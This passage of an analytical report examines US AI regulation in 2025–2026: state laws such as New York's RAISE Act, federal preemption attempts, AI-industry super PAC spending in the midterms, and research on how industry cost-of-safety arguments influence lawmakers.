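OpenAI and Google also tied regulation to national rivalry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that in global competition over AI, "policy decisions will determine the outcome". On this view, a safety rule that slows American developers is dangerous even if it costs little money, because a rival government could gain military and economic power from the delay.

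Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the argument holds only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and the lead makes the country safer than the abandoned safeguards would have. He disputes all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country could permanently give up its safeguards for an advantage that lasts only months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for adversaries too.

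His point about the shrinking gap can also support the other side, because when two competitors are close, even a short delay could change which is ahead. Abiri answers that neither would stay ahead for long, but that depends on how quickly each can copy the other's advances, which could change. His claim that regulation often helps innovation has weaker support. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules, and the studies of apps and investment after the GDPR mostly found losses. The third point matters most because it concerns what the safeguards prevent, which the industry usually leaves out of its argument.

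The China argument also applies much better to some state laws than to others. California's SB 53 regulates the companies that compete with Chinese developers to build the most advanced models. Colorado's law was mainly about whether software treats job applicants, borrowers and tenants fairly, and checking a tenant-screening program does little to slow the training of the next large model. Abiri's reply does not settle whether states should regulate AI themselves. Congress could replace all state AI laws with stricter national rules, which would address both his concerns and the complaint about a patchwork.

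### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Governor Polis supported the ban, even though he had signed Colorado's law, and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

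The president tried to achieve some of the same effect without Congress through the executive order of December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge one in court, as the Justice Department did when it joined xAI's case. The dispute continued after Colorado's concessions. Arnold & Porter reported in July 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, considered even the narrower law inadequate.

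Congress then considered a bargain in which companies would accept federal duties in return for relief from state laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected it almost immediately, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

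Obernolte and Trahan followed in July with the FRONTIER Act, which set audit, incident-reporting and risk-assessment requirements according to a developer's size. The sponsors said in their summary that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The industry's argument had therefore reached the people writing federal bills, and the June draft had included the override that companies wanted, but neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act became law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

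By 4 December 2026 the three main proposals in Congress had all dropped plans to override stronger state laws, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under any of them, a company could have to follow both the new federal rules and stricter state ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The first is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The second, Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in unintended ways, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would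 take 18 months to start.

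## Election spending and the AI companies' change of position in 2026

While Congress debated whether to override state AI laws, AI executives and investors spent heavily on congressional elections. They worked mainly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. There were two opposing networks, one that wanted light national rules and one that wanted stronger safeguards. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state lawmaker from Manhattan who had written an AI safety law.

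### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million. According to Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Ron Conway, the investor who had reportedly lobbied against California's SB 1047, was also a backer. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in the second half of 2025, as did Andreessen Horowitz, according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

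The network's stated goal was to elect candidates from both parties who would support a federal AI policy instead of a different approach in each state (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Its strategist Jesse Hunt told Wright that policymakers should not "stunt innovation" and let America's lead in AI slip. The network thus combined the patchwork argument with the one about foreign rivals.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First, which supports tighter regulation, in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. This condition only partly separates Anthropic's gift from election spending,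 because money given for other work can free up funds for campaigns.

Carson denied that Public First was a tool of Anthropic. He told the Associated Press that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). On those figures, Anthropic supplied 40 per cent of the first $50 million.

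Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, and Public First supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Gold noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to resist state AI laws.

### The RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

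Bores and a state senator, Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. According to Politico, Bores went through many drafts with contacts in the AI industry and dropped some of the requirements the industry disliked most, including outside audits. The legislature passed the bill by large margins in June 2025.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with one almost identical to California's SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how lawmakers won back some of what they had lost. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

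The table is based on the New York State Senate's texts of the June bill and the amended law, and on accounts by IAPP (an association of privacy professionals) and the law firm Hunton (*New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*).

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Computing cost above $100 million, or above $5 million if distilled from such a model | More than 10^26 calculations |
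| Test for the full duties | Computing cost | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in question | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Safety plan | Required before release | Required, but not before release |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
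| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A distilled model is a smaller one that learns from the output of a larger one. Under the amended law, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

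The changes brought the law closer to what industry wanted. Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but accepted the new version, according to Brown and colleagues. In her signing memorandum, Hochul came close to a cost argument when she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). But her objection was also to the bill's vagueness, and the passage gives no figure for the cost.

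By copying SB 53, New York also answered the patchwork argument. A company that already complies in California can reuse most of its work in New York, so the second law adds much less work than the first. The main differences are that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days and creates a new office that can make further rules.

### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025. It called the RAISE Act an example of state laws that would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. In December, it released its first advertisement against him, which warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws and said the bill would "CRUSH innovation", put New Yorkers out of work, and fail to protect the public. The advertisement made both a cost-of-safety argument and a futility argument, but Politico's account of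 the 42-second spot includes no estimate of the jobs or innovation that would be lost.

The advertisement probably did not cause the governor's changes. Rumours that Hochul might weaken the bill were already circulating when the advertisement appeared, and Think Big had spent only about $120,000 on it by late January, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

Six weeks later Think Big switched to immigration. Its second advertisement, which cost $326,000, attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies technology to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left the company because of it. He sent Think Big a letter demanding that it withdraw the advertisement, and pointed out that Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, had co-founded Palantir.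 Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told City & State in reply that Lonsdale had given to the Republican arm. Explaining the choice of subject, Vlasto told Politico that ICE was "going to be a potent issue" in a Democratic primary.

Bores had predicted that his opponents would avoid AI because most voters wanted it regulated. In a 2025 Gallup survey that both Gold and Wright cite, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules for AI, even if the technology advanced more slowly. The question tested one form of the cost argument, that safety rules slow development. It did not cover higher prices or fewer jobs, and people might have answered differently if it had.

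Public First also avoided the subject. In its first advertisement for Bores, it said that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Elsewhere, both networks mostly ran ordinary party messages, according to NBC News Clone's *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, a rewritten version of an NBC report from early in the campaign. Think Big praised two former members of Congress in Illinois for supporting the Affordable Care Act. Public First spent more than $1.6 million presenting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, as a progressive who would stand up to Trump. In Texas, American Mission's advertisement for the Republican Chris Gober promised to promote investment in technology but did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that other advertisements there funded by the AI industry also left it out.

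Carson explained that AI is not the first thing on voters' minds, and groups that campaign on Israel or cryptocurrency also advertise on other issues. Because the AI groups' advertisements mostly did not discuss AI, most voters who saw them never heard the cost argument, so their votes are not evidence of what they thought of it.

The spending could still influence lawmakers even if it persuaded no voters. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Politico that Leading the Future wanted "to scare other legislators into submission". Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology bills, called the campaign against Bores terrifying, though she said it had also made lawmakers more eager to help one another. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of an advertisement about immigration, the industry's money has changed the law rather than its argument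 about cost.

### The result in New York

According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, 42 per cent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, a total of at least $23.1 million. The two counts may not cover the same committees or dates. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, Bores's side supplied more than 60 per cent of the money on either count.

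He had other wealthy supporters. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. Guardrails Alliance, which joined late, spent $285,000, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so he was hardly the AI industry's candidate. Before the vote, Carson had told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's side would win either way.

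Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Calvin has an interest in that interpretation, and Bores's support may have risen for other reasons. The attacks may also have lost Bores votes. His rivals also used the money spent on his side against him, and one of them, Jack Schlossberg, described the race as a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

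On the same day in Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his state senate race. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had made AI money one of his targets. One state race proves little about the country, but neither result suggests that supporting AI safety rules made a candidate unelectable.

### The November results

Reports on the midterm elections gave several spending totals, which cover different groups and periods. The earliest figure below comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, in a story carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). The largest, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry.

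| Total | Whose spending | Races and period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | AI super PACs | Congressional races, up to mid-July | WYSU |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats, whole campaign | Stan |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together | Whole campaign | White |

White puts crypto spending at $170 million, which is consistent with an AI total of about $79 million. More than two-thirds of the $250 million was therefore unrelated to AI. The crypto industry also suffered the most expensive defeat, after spending $64 million to keep Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

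The AI networks' candidate also lost the competitive November race on which they spent the most. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, but the Democrat Annie Andrews beat her. Stan also cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the tally includes Republicans whom Public First had supported, and their defeats can't have been a vote against deregulation.

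Party affiliation better explains many of these losses. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), so a group that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose many of them whatever it stood for. Anger about data centres also played a part. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. People may oppose a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills or water supplies without having an opinion on whether a developer should publish a safety plan.

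The networks' victories are equally weak evidence that their spending changed results. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, and Leading the Future spent most of its money that autumn on safe seats. A super PAC that backs candidates who are almost certain to win can report a high success rate without having changed a result. White found this pattern in the crypto industry's figures, where the main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

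The industry seems to have concluded before the vote that its political spending was ineffective. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

### The September calls for slower development

By then the largest developers had changed their public position. In September 2026 Amodei urged slower development of frontier models, and OpenAI and xAI backed the call. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI, dismissed it. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) described a debate in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned about safety and critics replied that regulation could stifle innovation.

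Supporting the call for restraint extended a view Anthropic already held, but it was a sharper change of position for OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and its president was still one of the main donors to Leading the Future. xAI had challenged Colorado's AI law in court only months earlier. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can oppose state laws while favouring national or international limits. Supporting a call for restraint also requires less of a company than obeying a rule that enforces it.

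Supporters of SB 1047 could answer the charge that it protected big AI companies by pointing out that several of them opposed it. The companies' change of position took away that reply. After September 2026, opponents of safety rules could point to leading developers that wanted the whole industry to slow down. They no longer had to argue that the rules would ruin the companies they covered, and could say instead that those companies would gain while smaller rivals and the makers of cheaper open models would lose.

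*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points to the timing of large American developers' warnings of danger, which came "just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge". The timing is evidence of a commercial motive, and a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its rivals' costs more than its own. But cheap, powerful models that anyone can download would also be a reason for sincere alarm, so the timing fits both explanations. A better test is whom a rule covers and who pays for it.

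### Who is covered and who pays

The amended RAISE Act is a useful case because its text is final. It doesn't cover companies that only use or host other developers' models or build products on them, as DWT explains. A start-up that adapts an open model becomes a "frontier developer" only if it uses more than 10^26 calculations of its own, which few small companies could afford.

A developer that passes this threshold but has revenue of $500 million or less must report serious incidents. It must also publish a short report on each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A model card (the document that usually accompanies a release) is enough if it contains these details. The clause on fines in the New York State Senate's text names only large developers.

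Large developers also pay the regulator's running costs in "pro rata shares", though the law doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator costs $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally. Each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.004 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The criticism that the law burdens smaller companies therefore has some force for a developer that has just passed the threshold and competes with much larger ones, but little for a start-up, which pays nothing.

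Existing practice also favours the leaders. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds little to their costs. A new competitor would have to write its framework from scratch once its revenue was high enough for the law to apply.

The law restricts open models less than critics claim. It allows a developer to publish its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since its security requirement covers only unreleased weights. A developer must report an incident after learning of it, so a developer that can't see how people use its downloaded models may have less to report than a company that runs its own service.

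The revenue test also exempts many Chinese developers from the full duties. City & State notes that the original test, based on computing cost, would have covered foreign companies that generally have lower revenue, as well as heavily funded start-ups with almost none. But the law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company as large as Alibaba could face the full duties if its model passed the computing threshold and was available in New York. Enforcing them against a company in China would be hard, and if the state failed to do so, the burden would fall on American developers, including those accused of wanting the law for their own advantage.

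The charge would have been stronger against the bill lawmakers passed in June 2025. Its $5 million threshold for distilled models could have covered cheap copies of expensive ones, although the bill imposed duties only on developers it classed as large. Its ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk would have been hardest on open models, because a developer can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. Both provisions were dropped in the negotiations with Hochul.

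A law to slow frontier development could favor either small or large developers. A limit on only the largest training runs would hold back the leaders first and give smaller developers time to catch up. A requirement to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which one of the bills in Congress contains, would add a fixed cost to each release and burden small developers more than large ones. Opponents who treat every safety rule as protection for big companies ignore this difference, as do companies that call for restraint without saying who should be restrained.

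The companies mainly reply, as Anthropic did when it supported SB 53, that a binding rule keeps careful companies from being at a disadvantage to less careful competitors. This explains why a company might want regulation without wanting to harm small firms, and the exemptions in California and New York are consistent with this explanation. Bores gave a similar answer to the claim that his campaign served Anthropic. He told Brown and colleagues that the fight was between two ideologies rather than two companies, and that his supporters included teachers and progressive activists as well as tech workers.

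The reply is weaker on who should write the rules. Gounardes complained to City & State that technology and venture capital firms had tried to "literally write their own AI safety laws". Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also wants safeguards that make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. On this view, the danger is that rules the companies support will require too little of them. New York's experience gives some grounds for that worry, because the law that Leading the Future finally accepted mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of plans they already had.

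## Studies of how industry arguments reach lawmakers

Researchers have looked for wider patterns in Senate hearings, comments on federal rules, news reports and interviews with policy experts, because a single case like New York's AI law can't show how often industry gets its way. They have found that companies regularly tell officials that regulation would hold back innovation, and that companies have many ways to make this argument. They have found much less evidence that the argument changes the rules.

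### Business comments and federal rules

Before issuing a rule, an American agency must generally publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider what they say. Researchers can therefore compare the comments with the changes in the final text. The first studies to do this found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence, according to a review of the research by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reached a different conclusion. They found that business comments influenced the content of final rules and that other comments did not, as Fan and Yao (2026) summarise the result in *Who Gets Heeded?*

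That result covers who commented but not which arguments they used. Businesses may have succeeded by warning about costs or by supplying better information. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA officials in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

Alexander Love (2026) studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text in response about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-funded groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. An official document that repeats a company's warning about costs is therefore weak evidence that the warning had any effect.

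Fan and Yao tracked changes to the individual obligations within rules, such as deadlines and reporting duties. A long rule can contain hundreds of these, and most commenters object to only a few. The researchers began with 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rules from 2010 to 2022. With the help of a language model, they extracted 12,243 obligations from 29 of the draft rules, matched the comments to them and checked what happened to each obligation in the final rule.

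| Obligations in the draft | Share revised in the final rule |
|---|---|
| Five or more commenters addressed it | 69.0% |
| Fewer than five commenters, or none, addressed it | 51.5% |
| At least one commenter opposed it | 62.3% |
| At least one commenter supported it | 68.3% |

The first two rows may not reflect influence, because they combine different rules, and a controversial rule may attract more comments and also change more. Within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the obligations that drew the most comments. The confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may have been no difference. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

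Opposition made no clear difference either. However, some obligations had both supporters and opponents, and Fan and Yao counted any revision, whether it made the duty stricter or looser.

The study is also a poor test of business influence in particular. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and many organisations submit theirs this way, but only 1,634 of the comments in the analysis, or about 2 per cent, came from files. Fan and Yao separated organisations from individuals, but they had to guess from each comment's title, and their "organisations" include environmental groups as well as companies.

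### What commenters on AI policy cite

Many of the federal government's requests for comment on AI have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final text to compare with the comments. Tran and colleagues instead studied the evidence commenters gave to regulators. They collected 40 requests that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance, from ten agencies. They removed duplicate comments and more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. That left 2,664 comments, including 709 from businesses. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

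The table converts their results into the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited about eight times as many research articles, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the case in the legal terms that agencies use.

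These figures count against the theory that AI companies gain control by overwhelming regulators with research, at least through public comments. But counting citations misses what a company knows from its own business, such as the cost of running a filter, because there may be no source to cite. Warnings about Chinese competition, like OpenAI's and Google's, don't need many citations either. The researchers also left out additional files, where a trade group might put an economic study it had paid for, although only 165 submissions had more than one file.

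Tran and colleagues go further and call businesses "issue advocates", who narrow a regulator's options, and civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen them. Their data can't support those labels, because the researchers didn't record which policies a comment favoured, and a campaign group can cite thirty sources and still be advocating a single position.

Companies were also no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced 55 per cent of the self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society organisations and ten were companies. When companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of the papers had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities. The 64 per cent figure is based on only 117 citations.

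### What senators heard

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted statements by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American AI expressed national values and had to stay ahead of China's.

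The cost argument came up mainly under the third theme. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, so that Congress could reduce risks "without hindering innovation". Sam Altman of OpenAI said a new law should not stop innovation in open source models or by smaller companies and researchers working on a small scale.

Leach interprets Altman's remark as an appeal to the American dream, and finds it contradictory because the largest technology companies buy start-ups or hire away their staff. One quotation is weak support for that reading, and Altman's words also fit a request to exempt small developers. California and New York later exempted them from most of the duties in their laws. Whether a large company is using small firms' interests to advance its own depends on what it asks for. It gains nothing directly from an exemption that covers only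 small firms, but if it opposes the whole law on their behalf and succeeds, it avoids the duties too.

The best example of an idea passing from a witness to a senator concerns the benefits of AI. In the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. In the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation.

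In two of the other examples, the senator spoke before the industry witnesses did. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons contrasted American and Chinese values at the first hearing, before either witness Leach quotes on China had testified. The senators could have heard these ideas from industry elsewhere, or already believed them.

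The paper's list labels eight of the 21 witnesses simply as industry. Another five had mixed or past ties to the industry, including a former OpenAI employee who appeared at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. The witnesses were therefore more varied than Leach suggests in describing them as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach doesn't report how often each theme came up, or link any theme to a vote or a change in a bill.

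### The channels that experts describe

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about how companies influence AI policy. The interviewees worked on AI policy as congressional staff, academics, or members of think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most.

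| Channel | How it works | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
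| Media capture | Paying for sponsored content or co-hosting media events | 7 |

Cost-of-safety arguments are mostly a form of agenda-setting. Interviewees said companies told policymakers that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China, and presented safety and innovation as opposites. A former congressional staffer described a quieter method, in which a company moves the debate into technical details it knows far better than Congress does. Companies also work through trade associations, which can make one position look like an industry-wide consensus.

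The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. The list may have prompted some answers, and the sample wasn't random. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. Wei and colleagues also cite a finding that industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, which measures the industry's effort rather than its success.

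Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Dickinson instead expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape new rules to protect themselves from competitors. Competition came up in only three interviews, and in one of them an economist said barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 and long before leading developers called for restraint, so experts might answer differently now.

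News reports contain the same arguments. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues annotated 100 articles and marked 249 examples of what they considered mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to contentious readings of the law. Companies and governments most often justified these by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest is at stake. The first two are cost arguments, and the third often is. But three-quarters of the articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and journalists write more about open disputes than about routine contact. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

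### Safety as an argument against rules

Companies can also object to a rule in the name of safety. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, gathered examples from company letters, product announcements and responses to consultations. They sorted the technologies in these examples into those that help a company avoid existing law and those that help it influence future law.

One example of avoidance is federated learning, which trains a model on users' devices so that the company never collects their data. In 2021 Google told the EU that privacy technologies like this would make it hard to prove that training data met the AI Act's requirements. This was a cost-of-safety argument based on lost privacy rather than money. The final Act does not explicitly exempt these technologies, though it allows for trade secrets when companies summarise their data.

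The main example of how companies influence future law is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies treat the tests as reliable enough to support their own voluntary safety policies but describe the science as "nascent" when lawmakers propose binding rules. Writing about SB 1047, Anthropic called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which more research makes the voluntary policies look more credible, while the need for more research becomes a reason to delay legislation.

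The two positions may be consistent. A company can use an imperfect test to decide when to be more careful and still object to a fine that depends on the result. The EU's late standards show that legislators can pass a law before anyone has agreed how to comply with it. Anthropic also gave the amended SB 1047 cautious support. The objection that the science is immature would be more convincing if a company said which result would make it accept a binding rule.

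Google got more of what it wanted on open-source software. It asked the EU to exclude such software from the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final law exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency duties. This outcome is consistent with Google having influenced the law, but Yew and Judge don't examine who else asked for the exemption or why lawmakers agreed. They also don't argue that the privacy technologies fail to protect people; a privacy tool can work as advertised and also keep a company outside a privacy law.

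### Why influence is hard to prove

Lobbyists concentrate on decisions that could go either way, which can make them look more effective than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of bills contains 100 clauses that lawmakers are unsure about and 100 that they have settled. Lobbying has no effect, so lawmakers will change 60 per cent of the uncertain clauses and 10 per cent of the settled ones whether or not they are lobbied. If lobbyists target 80 of the uncertain clauses and 10 of the settled ones, lawmakers will change 54 per cent of the targeted clauses and 19 per cent of the others.

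| Clauses | Number | Changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbied | 90 | 48 + 1 = 49 | 54% |
| Not lobbied | 110 | 12 + 9 = 21 | 19% |

The lobbied clauses change almost three times as often, even though the lobbying has no effect. Lobbying can also look less effective than it is. A company that fights hardest against rules it will probably fail to stop will seem ineffective, even if it wins some concessions that nobody else could have won.

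Officials may also agree with a company before it contacts them, as Booker and Coons perhaps did. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already match their interests, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This support makes those beliefs more prominent, an influence that researchers would miss if they looked only for changed opinions.

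Much of the contact is private. A register may record that a meeting took place but not what anyone said, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Historians know how Ford lobbied against airbags because President Nixon secretly taped the meeting. Companies may also have the most influence before a draft exists. One of the interviewees called this potentially the most important stage, because it determines what the draft will look like. Studies that start with public comments miss this stage.

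### A better study

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by starting before they know the outcome and tracking individual duties rather than whole laws. They might list every duty in the first drafts of AI bills from ten states. Specialists who had seen no lobbying material would estimate how likely lawmakers were to weaken each duty. Other researchers would record every objection, who made it, and whether it concerned cost, vagueness, legal risk or something else. They would include failed objections and requests for stricter rules, which lists of industry victories leave out.

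The main comparison would be between duties in the same bill that the specialists had rated equally vulnerable:

effect of cost objections = share weakened with a cost objection − share weakened without one

If lawmakers weakened 45 of 100 duties that drew a cost objection and 30 of 100 similar duties that didn't, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. The researchers would also check dates, because a public objection can't explain a change lawmakers had already made. They could find some of the private contact through officials' calendars, public-records requests and confidential interviews with the people who drafted the bills. Lobbyists might still know things about a clause's chances that the specialists don't, and the 15 points would then include some of the same error as in the invented example.

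Researchers could remove that doubt with an experiment. They could write two accurate briefings on a bill, identical except that one included an estimate of the bill's cost, send each to a randomly chosen half of lawmakers' offices, and compare the amendments and votes that followed. None of the studies of AI policy described above assigned arguments at random.

The same method would work for public opinion. Gallup's question about keeping AI safety rules even if development slowed doesn't show how much the mention of slower development affected the answers. To find out, a pollster would have to omit that mention for a random half of the sample. With 1,000 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, a difference of less than about four points could easily be chance. With 100 legislative staff in each half, the threshold would be about 14 points, so a survey that small could miss an effect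 large enough to decide a close vote.
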